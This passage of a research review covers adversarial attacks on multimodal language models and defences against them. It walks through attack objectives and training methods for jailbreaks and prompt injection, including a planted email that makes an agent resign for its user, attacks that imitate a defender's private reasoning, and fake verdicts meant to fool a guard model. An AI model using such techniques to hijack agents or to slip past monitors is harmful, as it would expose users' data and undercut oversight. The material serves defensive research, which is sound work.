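Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, apply the min-max formula of Mądry and colleagues to complete answers. They use the loss from LLaVA's ordinary instruction tuning, which adds up −log p over the tokens of the correct answer. Write it as ℓ(θ; x, q, y) for weights θ, a picture x, a question q and a correct answer y. The inner step looks for the permitted change to the picture that raises it most:

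δ* = arg max ℓ(θ; x + δ, q, y), over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The outer step adjusts the weights θ to lower the loss on the attacked picture:

min over θ of E[ ℓ(θ; x + δ*, q, y) ].

Suppose the correct answer is "The light is red", and the model gives the four words probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.8. The loss is 0.49. An attack that cuts the probability of "red" to 0.05 raises the loss to 3.26. To find such an attack, PGD follows the gradient from the answer back through the language model, the projection layer and the encoder to the pixels. A change that moves the encoder's vectors without making the answer less likely does not raise the loss, so PGD is not guided towards it. However, every PGD step needs a forward and a backward pass through a language model with billions of weights.

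A targeted attack minimizes the same loss instead of maximizing it. The attacker chooses a sentence y and looks for the change to the input that makes the model most likely to output y.

### Robust encoders inside LLaVA

Malik and colleagues worked with LLaVA-1.5-7B, whose language model has about seven billion weights. They first used a test that took little compute to narrow the choice of starting encoder. For each robust encoder, they trained a single matrix to map its vectors onto CLIP's, then measured zero-shot classification under a ten-step attack at 1/255. Encoders trained on attacked web images with captions did well, and much better than those trained only on attacked ImageNet pictures.

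They then built a LLaVA around each of several encoders with ordinary two-stage training, and attacked the pictures with full access to the weights. The weaker attack ran 100 steps against one correct caption or answer. The stronger ensemble attack used several correct captions or answers as targets, and attacked the pictures that had withstood it again at higher numerical precision. The table gives averages over two captioning datasets and four question-answering datasets, with 500 pictures from each. "Under attack" means the ensemble attack at 8/255.

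| Encoder and training | Caption score, no attack | Caption score under attack | Answer accuracy, no attack | Answer accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.5% | 0.0% |
| Sim-CLIP (4/255) | 85.6 | 11.2 | 46.4% | 13.1% |
| FARE (4/255) | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| Small encoder, attacked ImageNet only | 54.3 | 7.3 | 36.6% | 10.1% |
| AdvXL giant, web then ImageNet | 85.7 | 34.4 | 45.8% | 22.4% |
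| AdvXL large, web only | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| AdvXL large, web only, plus attacks in instruction tuning | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% |
| Original CLIP, plus attacks in instruction tuning | 54.8 | below 1 | 36.6% | below 1% |

Replacing FARE with the large AdvXL encoder, which was trained on web data, raised the caption score under attack by 28.5 points. This encoder has the same architecture and size as CLIP's, so extra capacity cannot explain the gap, although it might have for ΔCLIP, but the training data still differ enormously.

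Malik and colleagues attribute the advantage to training on images with text, and say that scale alone is not enough. Their evidence for the second claim is weak, because the encoder trained only on labelled pictures was also small and used far less data. The two AdvXL rows are better evidence. The giant encoder had the same kind of web training as the large one, followed by more adversarial training on ImageNet labels, and it did worse on every measure. The final training on labels probably removed information needed for captioning.

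Scores also depended heavily on the choice of attack. At 8/255, LLaVA with FARE scored 39.0 on captions under the weaker attack, three times its score under the stronger ensemble attack. Undefended LLaVA answered 12.5% of questions correctly under the weaker attack and none under the ensemble attack.

FARE's low score does not seem to come from too little training of the language model on FARE's vectors. The main tests used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the language model's original weights unchanged. In a separate experiment, the researchers retrained all of the language model's weights for each encoder, and FARE's caption scores under attack averaged 13.6, almost the same as before.

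### When the encoder is fragile

Malik and colleagues adversarially trained LLaVA during its second stage, instruction tuning, by attacking the images with three PGD steps at 4/255. They trained the projection layer and the language model on the attacked images and kept the encoder frozen.

This failed with the ordinary CLIP encoder. The clean caption score fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and robustness under the ensemble attack stayed near zero. The model also became easier to fool with the weaker attack, where its caption score at 4/255, the strength used in training, dropped from 9.6 to 3.3. Attacking the pictures in both training stages raised the clean score slightly, to 60.8, but made no difference under the ensemble attack.

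The researchers suggest that fragile visual features destabilise the link between pictures and language. This could plausibly happen because a change of 4/255 to a picture can move its ordinary CLIP vector almost anywhere, so the language model is trained to give correct answers from vectors that contain little information about the picture. It can lower its loss by guessing from the question and common phrases, and a model that has learned to guess will also describe clean pictures badly.

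Malik and colleagues call a robust encoder a strict prerequisite, but their experiment does not fully support this because they kept the CLIP encoder, the weakest part of the system, fixed. Wang, Xie and colleagues trained the encoder during instruction tuning, and their model also broke down. Still, FARE hardens CLIP in two passes through ImageNet, so a longer run that also hardened the encoder might succeed. In practice, this would offer a developer little advantage over hardening the encoder first.

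### What whole-model training adds

Adversarial instruction tuning that started from the large web-trained encoder raised the caption score under attack from 41.6 to 43.5 and answer accuracy under attack from 25.9% to 30.2%. On clean inputs, the caption score fell from 96.1 to 92.1 and answer accuracy fell from 51.9% to 49.4%.

The caption gain is small and came mostly from COCO, where the score rose by 3.0 points, compared with 0.8 on Flickr30k, the other captioning set. Each set supplied 500 pictures, so some of the gain could be chance. The gain on questions is more convincing because all four datasets improved, three of them by about five percentage points. Under the weaker attack at 4/255, whole-model training changed neither average by more than half a point, so the benefit appears mainly when the attack is strong.

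A developer could get a similar result on captions by choosing a bigger encoder. With the next larger web-trained AdvXL encoder and no attacks in instruction tuning, LLaVA averaged 44.2 on attacked captions and 100.0 on clean ones. But the smaller encoder with whole-model training answered questions more accurately under attack, scoring 31.4% against 26.9% on OK-VQA and 18.4% against 17.8% on TextVQA. Answering a question depends more on how the language model uses the picture, which may be why training the language model helps more there.

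Malik and colleagues also varied which parts of the model learned from attacks, and when.

| Adversarial training of LLaVA with the large AdvXL encoder | Attacked caption score |
|---|---|
| None | 41.6 |
| Second stage, encoder fixed | 43.5 |
| Both stages, encoder fixed | 42.0 |
| Second stage, encoder also learning | 35.1 |
| Both stages, encoder also learning | 36.7 |

On captions, adversarial instruction tuning that also trained the encoder left the system less robust than no adversarial instruction tuning. On questions, it still helped a little in the second stage, raising accuracy under attack from 25.9% to 28.3%, but tuning with the encoder fixed raised it to 30.2%. Training the encoder gave slightly higher clean scores than keeping it fixed. The researchers conclude that the encoder's earlier robustness is valuable and easily damaged. The instruction data are tiny compared with the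 billion or so pictures the encoder was first trained on, and three attack steps may be too weak to preserve what it had learned. But Wang, Xie and colleagues kept training ΔCLIP and still gained robustness at 8/255. They used a larger training budget and a low learning rate for the encoder, and either could account for the difference.

Training with more attack steps did not help much. With one step, the model scored 42.1 on captions and 27.3% on questions when attacked. With three steps it scored 43.5 and 30.2%, and with five it scored 42.7 and 29.8%.

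### Evidence that the encoder decides

Two further experiments weaken the case for concentrating on the language model. In the first, Malik and colleagues built attacked pictures against one LLaVA and showed them to others with different encoders but the same kind of language model. Sharing a language model did not make the attacks transfer, even though they ran through it. Pictures built at 8/255 against the ordinary CLIP version cut its COCO caption score to 2.0 but left the version with the giant AdvXL encoder at 109.8, close to its clean score of 110.4. Pictures built against FARE, which is closely related to ordinary CLIP, did transfer to the CLIP version and lowered its score to 44.9.

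The second experiment gave LLaVA two encoders. With the giant AdvXL encoder alone, LLaVA kept a COCO score of 75.6 under the weaker attack at 8/255. Adding an ordinary CLIP encoder lowered the score to 10.9. The language model now received intact features from AdvXL and corrupted features from CLIP, and ordinary instruction tuning had not trained it to rely on the intact ones. A developer who adds a second encoder to capture finer detail can therefore undo the protection of the first.

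### Other pixel attacks and jailbreaks

Adversarial instruction tuning gave robustness to several search methods and budgets. Malik and colleagues tried the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches with a different loss, and a variant that keeps the changes smooth. Both gave results similar to those of the main attack. Under the ensemble attack, whole-model training added 3.9, 4.0 and 3.1 points to COCO caption scores at 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. For VQAv2 questions, the gains were 2.6, 3.2 and 5.2 percentage points. The largest budget was twice the one used in training. The search methods were not used in training, but they all made small changes to pixels.

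The researchers also tried to make the models output three fixed sentences, including a false request to reset a password, using 25 pictures per sentence and 10,000 steps per attack. FARE gave partial protection at 4/255, but most attacks succeeded against it at 8/255. The web-trained encoder suppressed these attacks with or without adversarial instruction tuning. It also did better against a black-box transfer attack built on five ordinary encoders at 16/255. In a test on 100 pictures, LLaVA with the large or next larger web-trained encoder identified the main object 10 to 12 percentage points more often than its closest robust rival.

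A jailbreak image is meant to make toxic text more likely, whereas the training attacks are meant to make correct answers less likely. Malik and colleagues built such images with Qi and colleagues' method, paired them with about 1,200 prompts designed to draw out toxic text, and counted the responses that an automatic classifier rated as toxic. The attacks were white-box and changed only the pixels.

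| LLaVA version | Toxic responses at 16/255 | At 64/255 | At 128/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 573 | 503 | 541 |
| FARE | 274 | 299 | 626 |
| Sim-CLIP | 238 | 422 | 454 |
| AdvXL large, web only | 217 | 272 | 271 |
| The same, plus attacks in instruction tuning | 196 | 252 | 261 |

Robustness to small pixel changes carried over to attacks with this new goal, even at perturbation budgets up to 32 times the one used in instruction tuning. Again, most of the reduction in toxic responses came from the encoder, and training the whole model removed a further 4% to 10% of them. FARE stopped protecting the model at a budget of 128/255, where it led to more toxic responses than ordinary CLIP.

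These counts include no result for ordinary pictures, and the prompts alone can provoke toxic text, so the attack may not have caused some of the remaining 196 responses. The search also evidently did not always find the best attack, because the undefended model gave fewer toxic responses at a budget of 64/255 than at 16/255, even though the larger budget permits every change that the smaller one does. A better attack might raise the counts for the robust models too.

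Robustness to attacks did not make the models reliable in bad viewing conditions. Between the mildest and the most severe simulated fog, caption scores on COCO fell by 14% with ordinary CLIP, 61% with the large web-trained encoder and 84% with FARE. Loss of contrast lowered scores by 31%, 95% and 94%, respectively. This is probably because adversarial training teaches an encoder to ignore faint differences between pixels, and fog leaves only faint differences. Other kinds of damage did less harm. The web-trained encoder handled random noise about as well as CLIP, and it lost less than CLIP under glass blur, elastic distortion and JPEG compression.

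As a small side benefit, whole-model training raised the F1 score on POPE from 83.4 to 84.8. POPE measures how well a model can tell whether particular objects are in a picture, and F1 balances false alarms against missed objects. Ordinary CLIP scored 86.4 and FARE 77.1. The same paper tests a defence that needs no retraining, which is to add random noise to pictures when the model is used.

### AdPO and preferred answers

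In *AdPO*, Liu, Gui and colleagues (2026) compute the training loss from the language model's answers but change only the encoder's weights. A developer can therefore put the new encoder into an existing system, which is also the main convenience of FARE. To save computation, they train the encoder with a language model of 450 million weights, then move it to LLaVA-1.5-7B.

Their method borrows from preference optimisation, which developers use to make chatbots favour the answers people like. For each picture x, the program first runs PGD to find an attacked version z whose encoder vector lies far from the original. This is FARE's attack and does not involve the language model. The program then asks the model to describe both pictures. It treats the description of the clean picture, y⁺, as the preferred answer and the description of the attacked one, y⁻, as the rejected answer. With π for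 the model in training and π₀ for a frozen copy, the first loss is

L₁ = −log σ( β log[ π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ] − β log[ π(y⁻|z) / π₀(y⁻|z) ] ).

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β is 0.1. The loss falls as the model becomes more likely than its frozen copy to give the preferred answer to the clean picture, and less likely to give the rejected answer to the attacked one. The method needs no human labels, but it treats any mistake in the model's description of a clean picture as correct.

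L₁ has an obvious gap. It discourages one bad answer to the attacked picture without rewarding a good one, so the model could replace one wrong caption with another. A second loss fills the gap by asking for the clean description when the model receives the attacked picture:

L₂ = −Σₜ stop( π(yₜ⁺|z) ) · log π(yₜ⁺|z).

Each token's probability also depends on the tokens before it, which the formula leaves out. As in *Sim-CLIP*, the program treats the part marked "stop", here the token's current probability, as a constant. In ordinary training, a token's gradient grows as its probability shrinks, so a few very unlikely tokens can dominate. Multiplying by the probability cancels this effect. *AdPO* uses this weighting because ordinary training on the correct answer tends to overfit. The full loss is L₁ + λL₂. Raising λ improved robustness up to about λ = 1 and hardly affected clean performance.

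The results in *AdPO* look strong. With the encoder trained at 2/255, LLaVA scored 115.3 on clean COCO captions, almost matching the original model's 115.5. Under white-box attack at 4/255, it scored 47.6. FARE trained at the same budget scored 109.9 on clean captions and 31.0 under attack. On VQAv2 questions, accuracy under attack was 37.6% with AdPO and 23.0% with FARE. In 100 targeted attacks of 10,000 steps each at 4/255, none succeeded against AdPO and three did against FARE.

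Part of the lead on attacked pictures comes from FARE's training budget. The version of FARE trained at 4/255 comes much closer when captioning attacked pictures, scoring 40.9 in *Robust CLIP*, but it loses more on clean ones.

Malik and colleagues retested AdPO with their ensemble attack at 4/255 and 8/255 on COCO and VQAv2. AdPO still did better than FARE on clean and attacked images, but the attack limited both to a similar degree. Malik and colleagues attribute this to staying compatible with CLIP. AdPO has no term that ties its vectors to CLIP's, but its encoder has to work with a language model that was trained on CLIP's vectors, which amounts to a looser version of the same restriction. On present evidence, AdPO protects an existing LLaVA better than FARE does, but building a new LLaVA around a web-trained encoder is a stronger defence.

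### Training the model to refuse

Defences against jailbreaks can set an easier target, which is for the model to decline the harmful request even if it can't describe the attacked picture correctly. Yin, Cao and colleagues (2025) use this target in SafeMLLM, a method they present in *Towards Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks*.

Their training attack contains no picture. Because images and text reach the language model as one sequence of vectors, the attack can simply place eight free vectors A before the harmful request q, where an image would go, and eight more, B, after it, where an attacker might add text. It can change them without any perturbation budget. A commercial language model writes two replies to each request, the opening c of a compliant answer ("Sure, here are the steps") and a refusal r. The attack adjusts A and B for 40 steps to lower

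L = −log p(c | A, q, B) − λ log σ( log p(c | A, q, B) − log p(r | A, q, B) ), with λ = 0.1.

The first term makes compliance likely, but the model may still refuse if refusal is also likely, so the second term makes compliance more likely than refusal. Yin and colleagues did not just lower the probability of refusal, because that can make the model produce nonsense, which is useless to an attacker.

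To train the defence, the program holds A and B fixed, swaps c and r in the formula, and updates the model to prefer the refusal. It uses LoRA to change the language model and the layer that connects it to the encoder, but leaves the encoder unchanged. Each round also includes ordinary questions about pictures with their correct answers. Without these, InstructBLIP-13B, one of the models tested, refused ordinary requests as well, which lowered its quality score from GPT-4 from 7.3 to 2.0 out of 10. Training took about four hours on one processor, with only 100 harmful requests and 500 ordinary examples.

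The researchers tested six open models with 7 or 13 billion weights, using six attacks from earlier work. The table gives the average share of harmful requests that succeeded, with one attack input per request. CAT is an earlier method that trains the language model on attacks before it is connected to the encoder.

| Test attack | What the attacker changes | No defence | CAT | SafeMLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
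| GCG | A string of 32 tokens after the request | 59.0% | 9.7% | 0.0% |
| ImgJP | Pixels, to produce a compliant opening | 64.0% | 19.8% | 1.5% |
| Qi and colleagues' image attack | Pixels, to produce toxic text | 35.8% | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| AutoDAN | Natural wording around the request | 81.2% | 26.0% | 0.2% |
| FigStep | The request, written in a picture | 35.0% | 18.7% | 0.0% |
| MM-SafetyBench | Harmful keywords, written in a generated picture | 16.5% | 7.9% | 0.1% |

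GCG resembles the training attack most closely. It also adds material after the request to make the model begin with a compliant reply, although it has to use real tokens. ImgJP shares that goal but works through pixels, which SafeMLLM never attacked in training. The attack of Qi and colleagues also works through pixels, and it has a different goal. AutoDAN is even less similar, since it rewrites text with a genetic algorithm instead of following gradients. FigStep and MM-SafetyBench are fully held out, because they rely on readable text in pictures and involve no optimisation. SafeMLLM stopped nearly all of them, which is the best evidence so far that training on one kind of jailbreak can protect against others.

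Fixed training examples did much less against optimised attacks. VLGuard, which trains a model on harmful pictures and questions paired with safe answers, cut FigStep's success rate on the two LLaVA models from 43% to 1%. But it lowered the success rate of ImgJP only from 67% to 62%, and that of AutoDAN from 82.5% to 71%. Recomputing the attack as the model changes therefore seems to matter.

With the full SafeMLLM method, ImgJP never succeeded on MiniGPT-4-13B or InstructBLIP-13B. Without the second term in the attack and defence losses, it succeeded in 23% of cases on MiniGPT-4-13B and 18% on InstructBLIP-13B. Without the vectors before the request, the rates were 5% and 23%, so those vectors seem to stand in for an image. Attacking a real image in training gave similar protection on LLaVA, but each round took 264 seconds on the 13-billion-weight version, compared with 39 seconds for SafeMLLM.

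The near-zero rates should be read with some caution. The attackers had the retrained weights, but they used methods and settings from earlier papers that were not designed around SafeMLLM. ImgJP optimised a single image for all the requests and ran for only 100 steps, whereas *Robust CLIP* used 10,000 for its targeted attacks. FigStep used 50 requests per model, and zero successes in 50 is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 6%. The quality test used ordinary questions, so it would not show whether a model refuses harmless requests because they sound dangerous.

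### Attacking pictures and text together

Lu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Multimodal Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*, attack both the image and the text during training. Their method, ProEAT, became E2AT in a January 2026 revision, but the figures here come from the 2025 version. They use PGD to alter the image and a second attack to alter the text of a harmful request. Leaving the encoder unchanged, they first train the projection layer to reduce the squared distance between the vectors for clean and attacked images. They then train that layer jointly with the language model, which learns to move away from harmful answers. The method also adjusts the balance between ordinary and adversarial examples during training.

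One comparison in the paper is directly relevant to the choice between hardening the encoder and training the whole model. It includes success rates for two black-box jailbreaks that use images, and accuracy on ordinary inputs.

| Version of LLaVA | FigStep success | Success with query-relevant pictures | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 36% | 32% | 55% |
| *Robust CLIP* encoder | 34% | 25% | 50% |
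| ProEAT | 4% | 16% | 53% |

The hardened encoder barely affected FigStep, as expected, because the attack contains no faint noise for it to resist. ProEAT reduced FigStep's success by nine tenths, even though requests written in pictures are quite unlike PGD's pixel changes. The other attack, which pairs a request with related pictures, still succeeded half as often as before. Across five attacks and three models, Lu and colleagues report an average advantage of 34 percentage points over earlier defences. They assume an attacker who can only send inputs through a public interface, so their results give less assurance than SafeMLLM's for a model with public weights.

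SafeMLLM and ProEAT both succeeded with ordinary, fragile encoders, which seems to contradict the finding of Malik and colleagues that a robust encoder must come first. The reason is probably that captioning an attacked picture requires details that the attack has erased from the encoder's vectors, while refusing only requires the model to recognise a harmful request. That request remained readable in all six of the attacks that Yin and colleagues used. ImgJP, for example, corrupts the picture but leaves the typed request intact, while FigStep puts the request in the picture and adds no noise. A harder test would write the request in a picture and then alter the pixels so that the encoder still conveys its meaning but doesn't trigger the refusal. Refusal training also offers no protection when the request is harmless but the picture has been altered, for example to make a model report a red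 traffic light as green.

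## The case for repeated automated attack and retraining of deployed models

Attackers keep inventing new methods after a company has finished training a model. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have both concluded that no single round of adversarial training can keep up. They run automated attackers that continually search for inputs on which the current model fails, and they train new releases on the results. Both companies aim to find attacks before outsiders do and to make the remaining ones take more effort, but neither expects this to make a model immune.

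Their main concern is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model handles for a user, such as an email or a file. Visual prompt injections are one form of this attack. In a direct prompt injection, the user types instructions meant to override the developer's. Most of the published evidence concerns text, and much less concerns images or screenshots.

### Gemini before and after adversarial fine-tuning

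*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, provides the clearest evidence that one round of attack and retraining is not enough. The researchers attacked versions of Gemini that could read a user's email and calendar and call functions to act on them. The attacker sends an email or shares a calendar event, and the user asks for a summary of it. The attack succeeds if Gemini then calls a function that sends private information, such as a passport number, to the attacker.

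The attacker knows neither the private information nor the rest of the conversation, and so needs one planted text a that works in as many cases as possible:

maximise over a: E[ S( M(u, d, a) ) ].

Here u is the user's request, d is the private data, and M is the model. S is 1 if the model makes the leaking function call and 0 otherwise. The attack program estimates the average of S on invented conversations, improves the attack text, and tests it on conversations it has not used. Against an undefended Gemini 2.0, a highly successful text cost less than $10 to produce.

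To train Gemini 2.5, the researchers generated varied conversations involving many tools, then produced thousands of planted texts that made the model misbehave. To get correct answers, they added a warning against revealing private information and kept the responses in which the model ignored the planted text and did what the user had asked. Gemini learned to give these responses without the warning. The researchers also used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outcomes instead of showing it a correct answer to copy. The training included the email function but not the calendar function.

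The attack success rate fell from 92% to 18% on a fixed set of 1,799 prompts, which used attacks built against Gemini 2.0 and tools absent from the training. The researchers then ran the attack programs again, this time against Gemini 2.5. Each figure in the table is the share of test conversations in which the best planted text worked, with one attempt per conversation. TAP and actor-critic write their attacks in ordinary language, while beam search adds a string of random-looking tokens.

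| Where the text was planted | Attack method | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email (in the training) | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email | Actor-critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email | Beam search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar (not in the training) | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar | Actor-critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar | Beam search | 98.6% | 0% |

The average attack success rate fell by about 47 percentage points, but TAP still succeeded almost every time through the calendar tool. Shi and colleagues had used TAP to make the training data, yet a new tool and newly optimised text were enough to defeat the training. They acknowledge that testing on the fixed set alone would have led them to overestimate Gemini 2.5's robustness.

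With the warning back in the prompt, TAP's success rate through the calendar fell from 94.6% to 6.2%. Its success rate against Gemini 2.0, which had the warning but not the adversarial training, was 10.8%. In this case, the warning accounted for most of the reduction. It also has a drawback, since a user may want the model to share private details with someone they trust.

The comparison between the two models does not isolate the effect of training, because Gemini 2.5 was also more capable. Shi and colleagues suspect that the added capability made attacks in ordinary language harder to stop, since they found that models that follow instructions better can be easier to attack. They saw no noticeable loss in general performance, and Gemini 2.5 matched other leading models on a public chatbot leaderboard. All the figures above are for text.

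### The Atlas loop

ChatGPT Atlas is a web browser with an agent that views pages, clicks and types for the user. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company came to attack and retrain the agent routinely.

The attacker is a language model that OpenAI trains by reinforcement learning to find injections that work on the browser agent. It drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator, which runs the agent on the draft and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker uses this record to revise the draft, and it can repeat the cycle several times before submitting a final version. Outside attackers do not see the agent's full reasoning, which gives OpenAI's attacker an advantage.

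OpenAI chose reinforcement learning partly because serious attacks take many steps, and their success may be clear only at the end. In its example, the attacker plants an email in the user's inbox with instructions to write a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asks the agent for an out-of-office reply, the agent finds the email, follows it and resigns on the user's behalf. According to OpenAI, the attacker can steer the agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps, and it found strategies that had not appeared in outside reports or in the company's human red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses.

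OpenAI then trains new versions of the agent against the attacker, prioritizing attacks that still succeed. By December 2025 it had released one such version to all Atlas users. Records of successful attacks also show where to change the monitoring, the safety instructions in the agent's context and other safeguards around the model. If OpenAI sees outsiders using a new technique, it can imitate the technique and put it through the same process.

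The post describes the procedure but gives no success rates from before or after retraining, so it does not show how much retraining helped. The agent works from what is on the screen, but the resignation attack is text in an email, and OpenAI reports nothing separately about images. OpenAI compares prompt injection to online scams and considers it unlikely ever to be fully solved. The company still advises users to keep the agent logged out of accounts it does not need and to check the agent's confirmation requests before approving them.

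### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

OpenAI published much more about GPT-Red, a later attacker that it used in training GPT-5.6. Nasr and colleagues had argued in 2025 that training on a fixed collection of attacks leaves a model vulnerable to adaptive ones. To address this problem, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, trained the attacker and a group of defending models at the same time, a method known as self-play. GPT-Red began as a copy of GPT-5.5. Its training took about as much computation as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model, which made it the largest safety training run that any developer had documented.

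Each round starts with an ordinary task, such as searching the web or editing code. The program chooses a defender, a goal for the attacker and a place to insert the attack. The goal might be to make the defender send a secret key to an outside address. GPT-Red may change only one tool response, such as a search result or an email, or a few files that an outsider could plausibly control. It usually receives the user's latest message and the original content it will change.

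GPT-Red can write and run code and test draft attacks on the defender a limited number of times. After a test, it sometimes receives the defender's full run, and often the probabilities the defender gave to its tokens. It then submits one final attack. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules, for instance by changing something a real attacker could not reach. If the attack passes, the program inserts it and the defender continues its task.

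GPT-Red earns a reward if a valid attack achieves its goal, and nothing if the attack is invalid. The defender earns a reward for resisting the attack and completing the user's task. If it didn't have to complete the task, it could score well by stopping work whenever it met anything unfamiliar. After each round, the program updates both models and starts another.

Wallace and colleagues tested the idea on a smaller scale with direct injections in text. The attacker's success rate repeatedly rose and fell as the attacker found new strategies and the defender learned to block them. This defender was more robust on held-out tests than defenders trained against an unchanging attacker, even one that could try out its drafts first. This is good evidence for continuing to train the attacker, at least for direct injections.

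An attacker trained against a single defender tended to settle on a narrow class of attacks, while one trained against several learned to look for each defender's weaknesses. In one experiment with nine defenders, attacks that worked on one did not always work on the others. Some strategies appeared only late in training, such as planting text that imitates the defender's private reasoning so that the defender treats the attacker's instructions as its own conclusions.

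OpenAI's shorter announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), compares the finished attacker with people on scenarios from a public red-teaming competition held in late 2025. GPT-Red found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the human competitors. Part of this lead comes from being able to test attacks, since plain GPT-5.5 only matched the humans without testing and did much better with it. Wallace and colleagues add that people may still think of kinds of attack that GPT-Red has not tried.

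GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It practised on a simulation, then posed as a trusted administrator and got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50. It also made the agent cancel another customer's order.

### Measured gains in GPT-5.6 and GPT-6

OpenAI added GPT-Red's injections to the training of GPT-5.6. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. On the company's hardest benchmark of direct injections, it failed one sixth as often as OpenAI's best model from four months earlier. GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of attempts at the attack that imitates private reasoning, up from 5.2% for GPT-5.1. OpenAI found no loss of ordinary capabilities.

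Indirect injections remained harder to stop. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that they succeeded against Sol in an average of 3.77% of attempts.

Wallace and colleagues also tested whether the training carried over to new cases. They trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a collection of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also held back from training one dataset from each kind of task, and everything involving coding agents. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each of these tests and 89% in the best one. Some scoring errors made a perfect result impossible, but many of the strongest attacks evidently still worked.

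When GPT-Red made new attacks on GPT-5.6 in the scenarios of the 2025 competition, fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded. GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack that people had written for that competition, after the researchers corrected one scoring mistake. Those human attacks predate GPT-5.6, and the other tests use new tasks but the same attacker that supplied the training data. The tests therefore show that GPT-5.6 learned to resist GPT-Red, but they are weaker evidence that it can resist other attackers.

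The benefit did not clearly extend to jailbreaks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that the versions released in August did about as well as recent predecessors against attackers who adapt over several turns of conversation. GPT-Red had received less training on jailbreaks and on long conversations. On an older, fixed set of injections in the same update, Sol scored 100% and the earlier models scored at least 99.8%, so that set can no longer be used to distinguish them.

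OpenAI continued the approach with its next model. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that resistance to indirect injections rose from 96.23% to 99.79% per attempt, so the failure rate fell about eighteenfold. Resistance to direct injections reached 99.99%. Both tests come from the GPT-Red programme, so they have the same limitation as the tests of GPT-5.6.

The jailbreak tests on Astra are more informative about transfer. Half the prompts in OpenAI's fixed sets came from an attacker model that had supplied no training data, and Astra refused most of them. In the longer conversations, all the attackers were held out and quite different from those used in training, and Astra again improved on earlier models. The fixed prompts exaggerate the improvement somewhat, because OpenAI generated them to defeat its earlier models. OpenAI credits new training techniques for Astra's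 resistance to jailbreaks, so the gain may not come from GPT-Red alone.

### Images in GPT-Red and screenshots in WARD

In part of GPT-Red's training, Wallace and colleagues gave the attacker an image generator and required it to submit a finished picture. In some tasks the picture filled part of a web page in a screenshot, such as a banner advertisement or a comment box. In others it appeared among search results or in a retrieved document. A picture that replaced an existing image had to keep the facts needed for the user's task. For example, GPT-Red produced a convincing coffee-shop receipt that contained a web address for sending out the user's data.

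Such pictures contain readable instructions, so this training does not address the faint pixel changes that PGD produces. Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red was trained less on images than on text, and they give no separate image results for GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6's high scores are therefore not evidence about how it handles screenshots.

*WARD* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an openly documented system from the National University of Singapore, leaves the web agent unchanged and adds a separate guard trained to check each page while the agent works. The guard is a small vision-language model with 0.8 billion or 2 billion weights. It takes the user's request, the page's code and a screenshot, and outputs whether they contain a prompt injection, where it is and what it is meant to achieve.

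The researchers first trained the guard on 177,585 examples from 709 web addresses and ten simulated services, such as email and social media. About half the examples were malicious, with the injection in the code, the screenshot or both. Many of the harmless examples had text added in the same kinds of banners and pop-ups, which kept the guard from treating every inserted message as an attack.

A guard is itself a model that reads the page, so an attacker can include a message telling it to report that the page is safe. The second stage of training therefore used 10,500 harmless pages and 10,500 malicious pages with such messages.

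In the third stage, the guard faced an attacker that adapted to it. The attacker, a language model, wrote injections for a set of pages, with up to five tries per page. It recorded what had worked and used the guard's explanations to improve its next attempt. A separate check discarded injections that had lost their harmful purpose or looked out of place. The researchers then trained the guard by reinforcement learning on the attacks that had got past it. The guard earned 1 point for the right verdict and the right location, half a point for the right verdict with the wrong location, and nothing for a wrong verdict. The attacker then started again on the updated guard.

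Both sizes of WARD caught every attack in four outside benchmarks. Two of these are easy, since GPT-5.4 also caught every attack in them without special training. GPT-5.4 did worst on VPI, where it caught 85%, but VPI and WARD have the same lead author. WARD also raised few false alarms, flagging about 0.25% of 7,605 steps on ordinary web tasks, while two versions of an earlier guard flagged 7% and 13%.

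Cao and colleagues tested image attacks aimed at the guard by adding a fake verdict, in the guard's own output format, to the screenshots in VPI. The larger guard caught 46% of these attacks without the second training stage and all of them with it, although the wording of the fake verdicts had not appeared in training.

Cao and colleagues then ran their own adaptive attacker on unseen pages with ten tries each, twice as many as in training. The attacker got past the guard in 3.1% and 5.6% of cases in the final round. A different attacker, from the PIArena framework, succeeded in about 3% of 1,700 cases against either size of WARD, compared with 92% against PromptArmor, an earlier defence. The PIArena test is a stronger test of transfer, but it used only text.

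WARD's visual attacks are readable messages, like GPT-Red's. Cao and colleagues have published the guard's weights, so an attacker could also use PGD to alter a screenshot so that the guard misses a message the agent still reads. None of the tests described here includes this attack.

### Attacks from outside the loop

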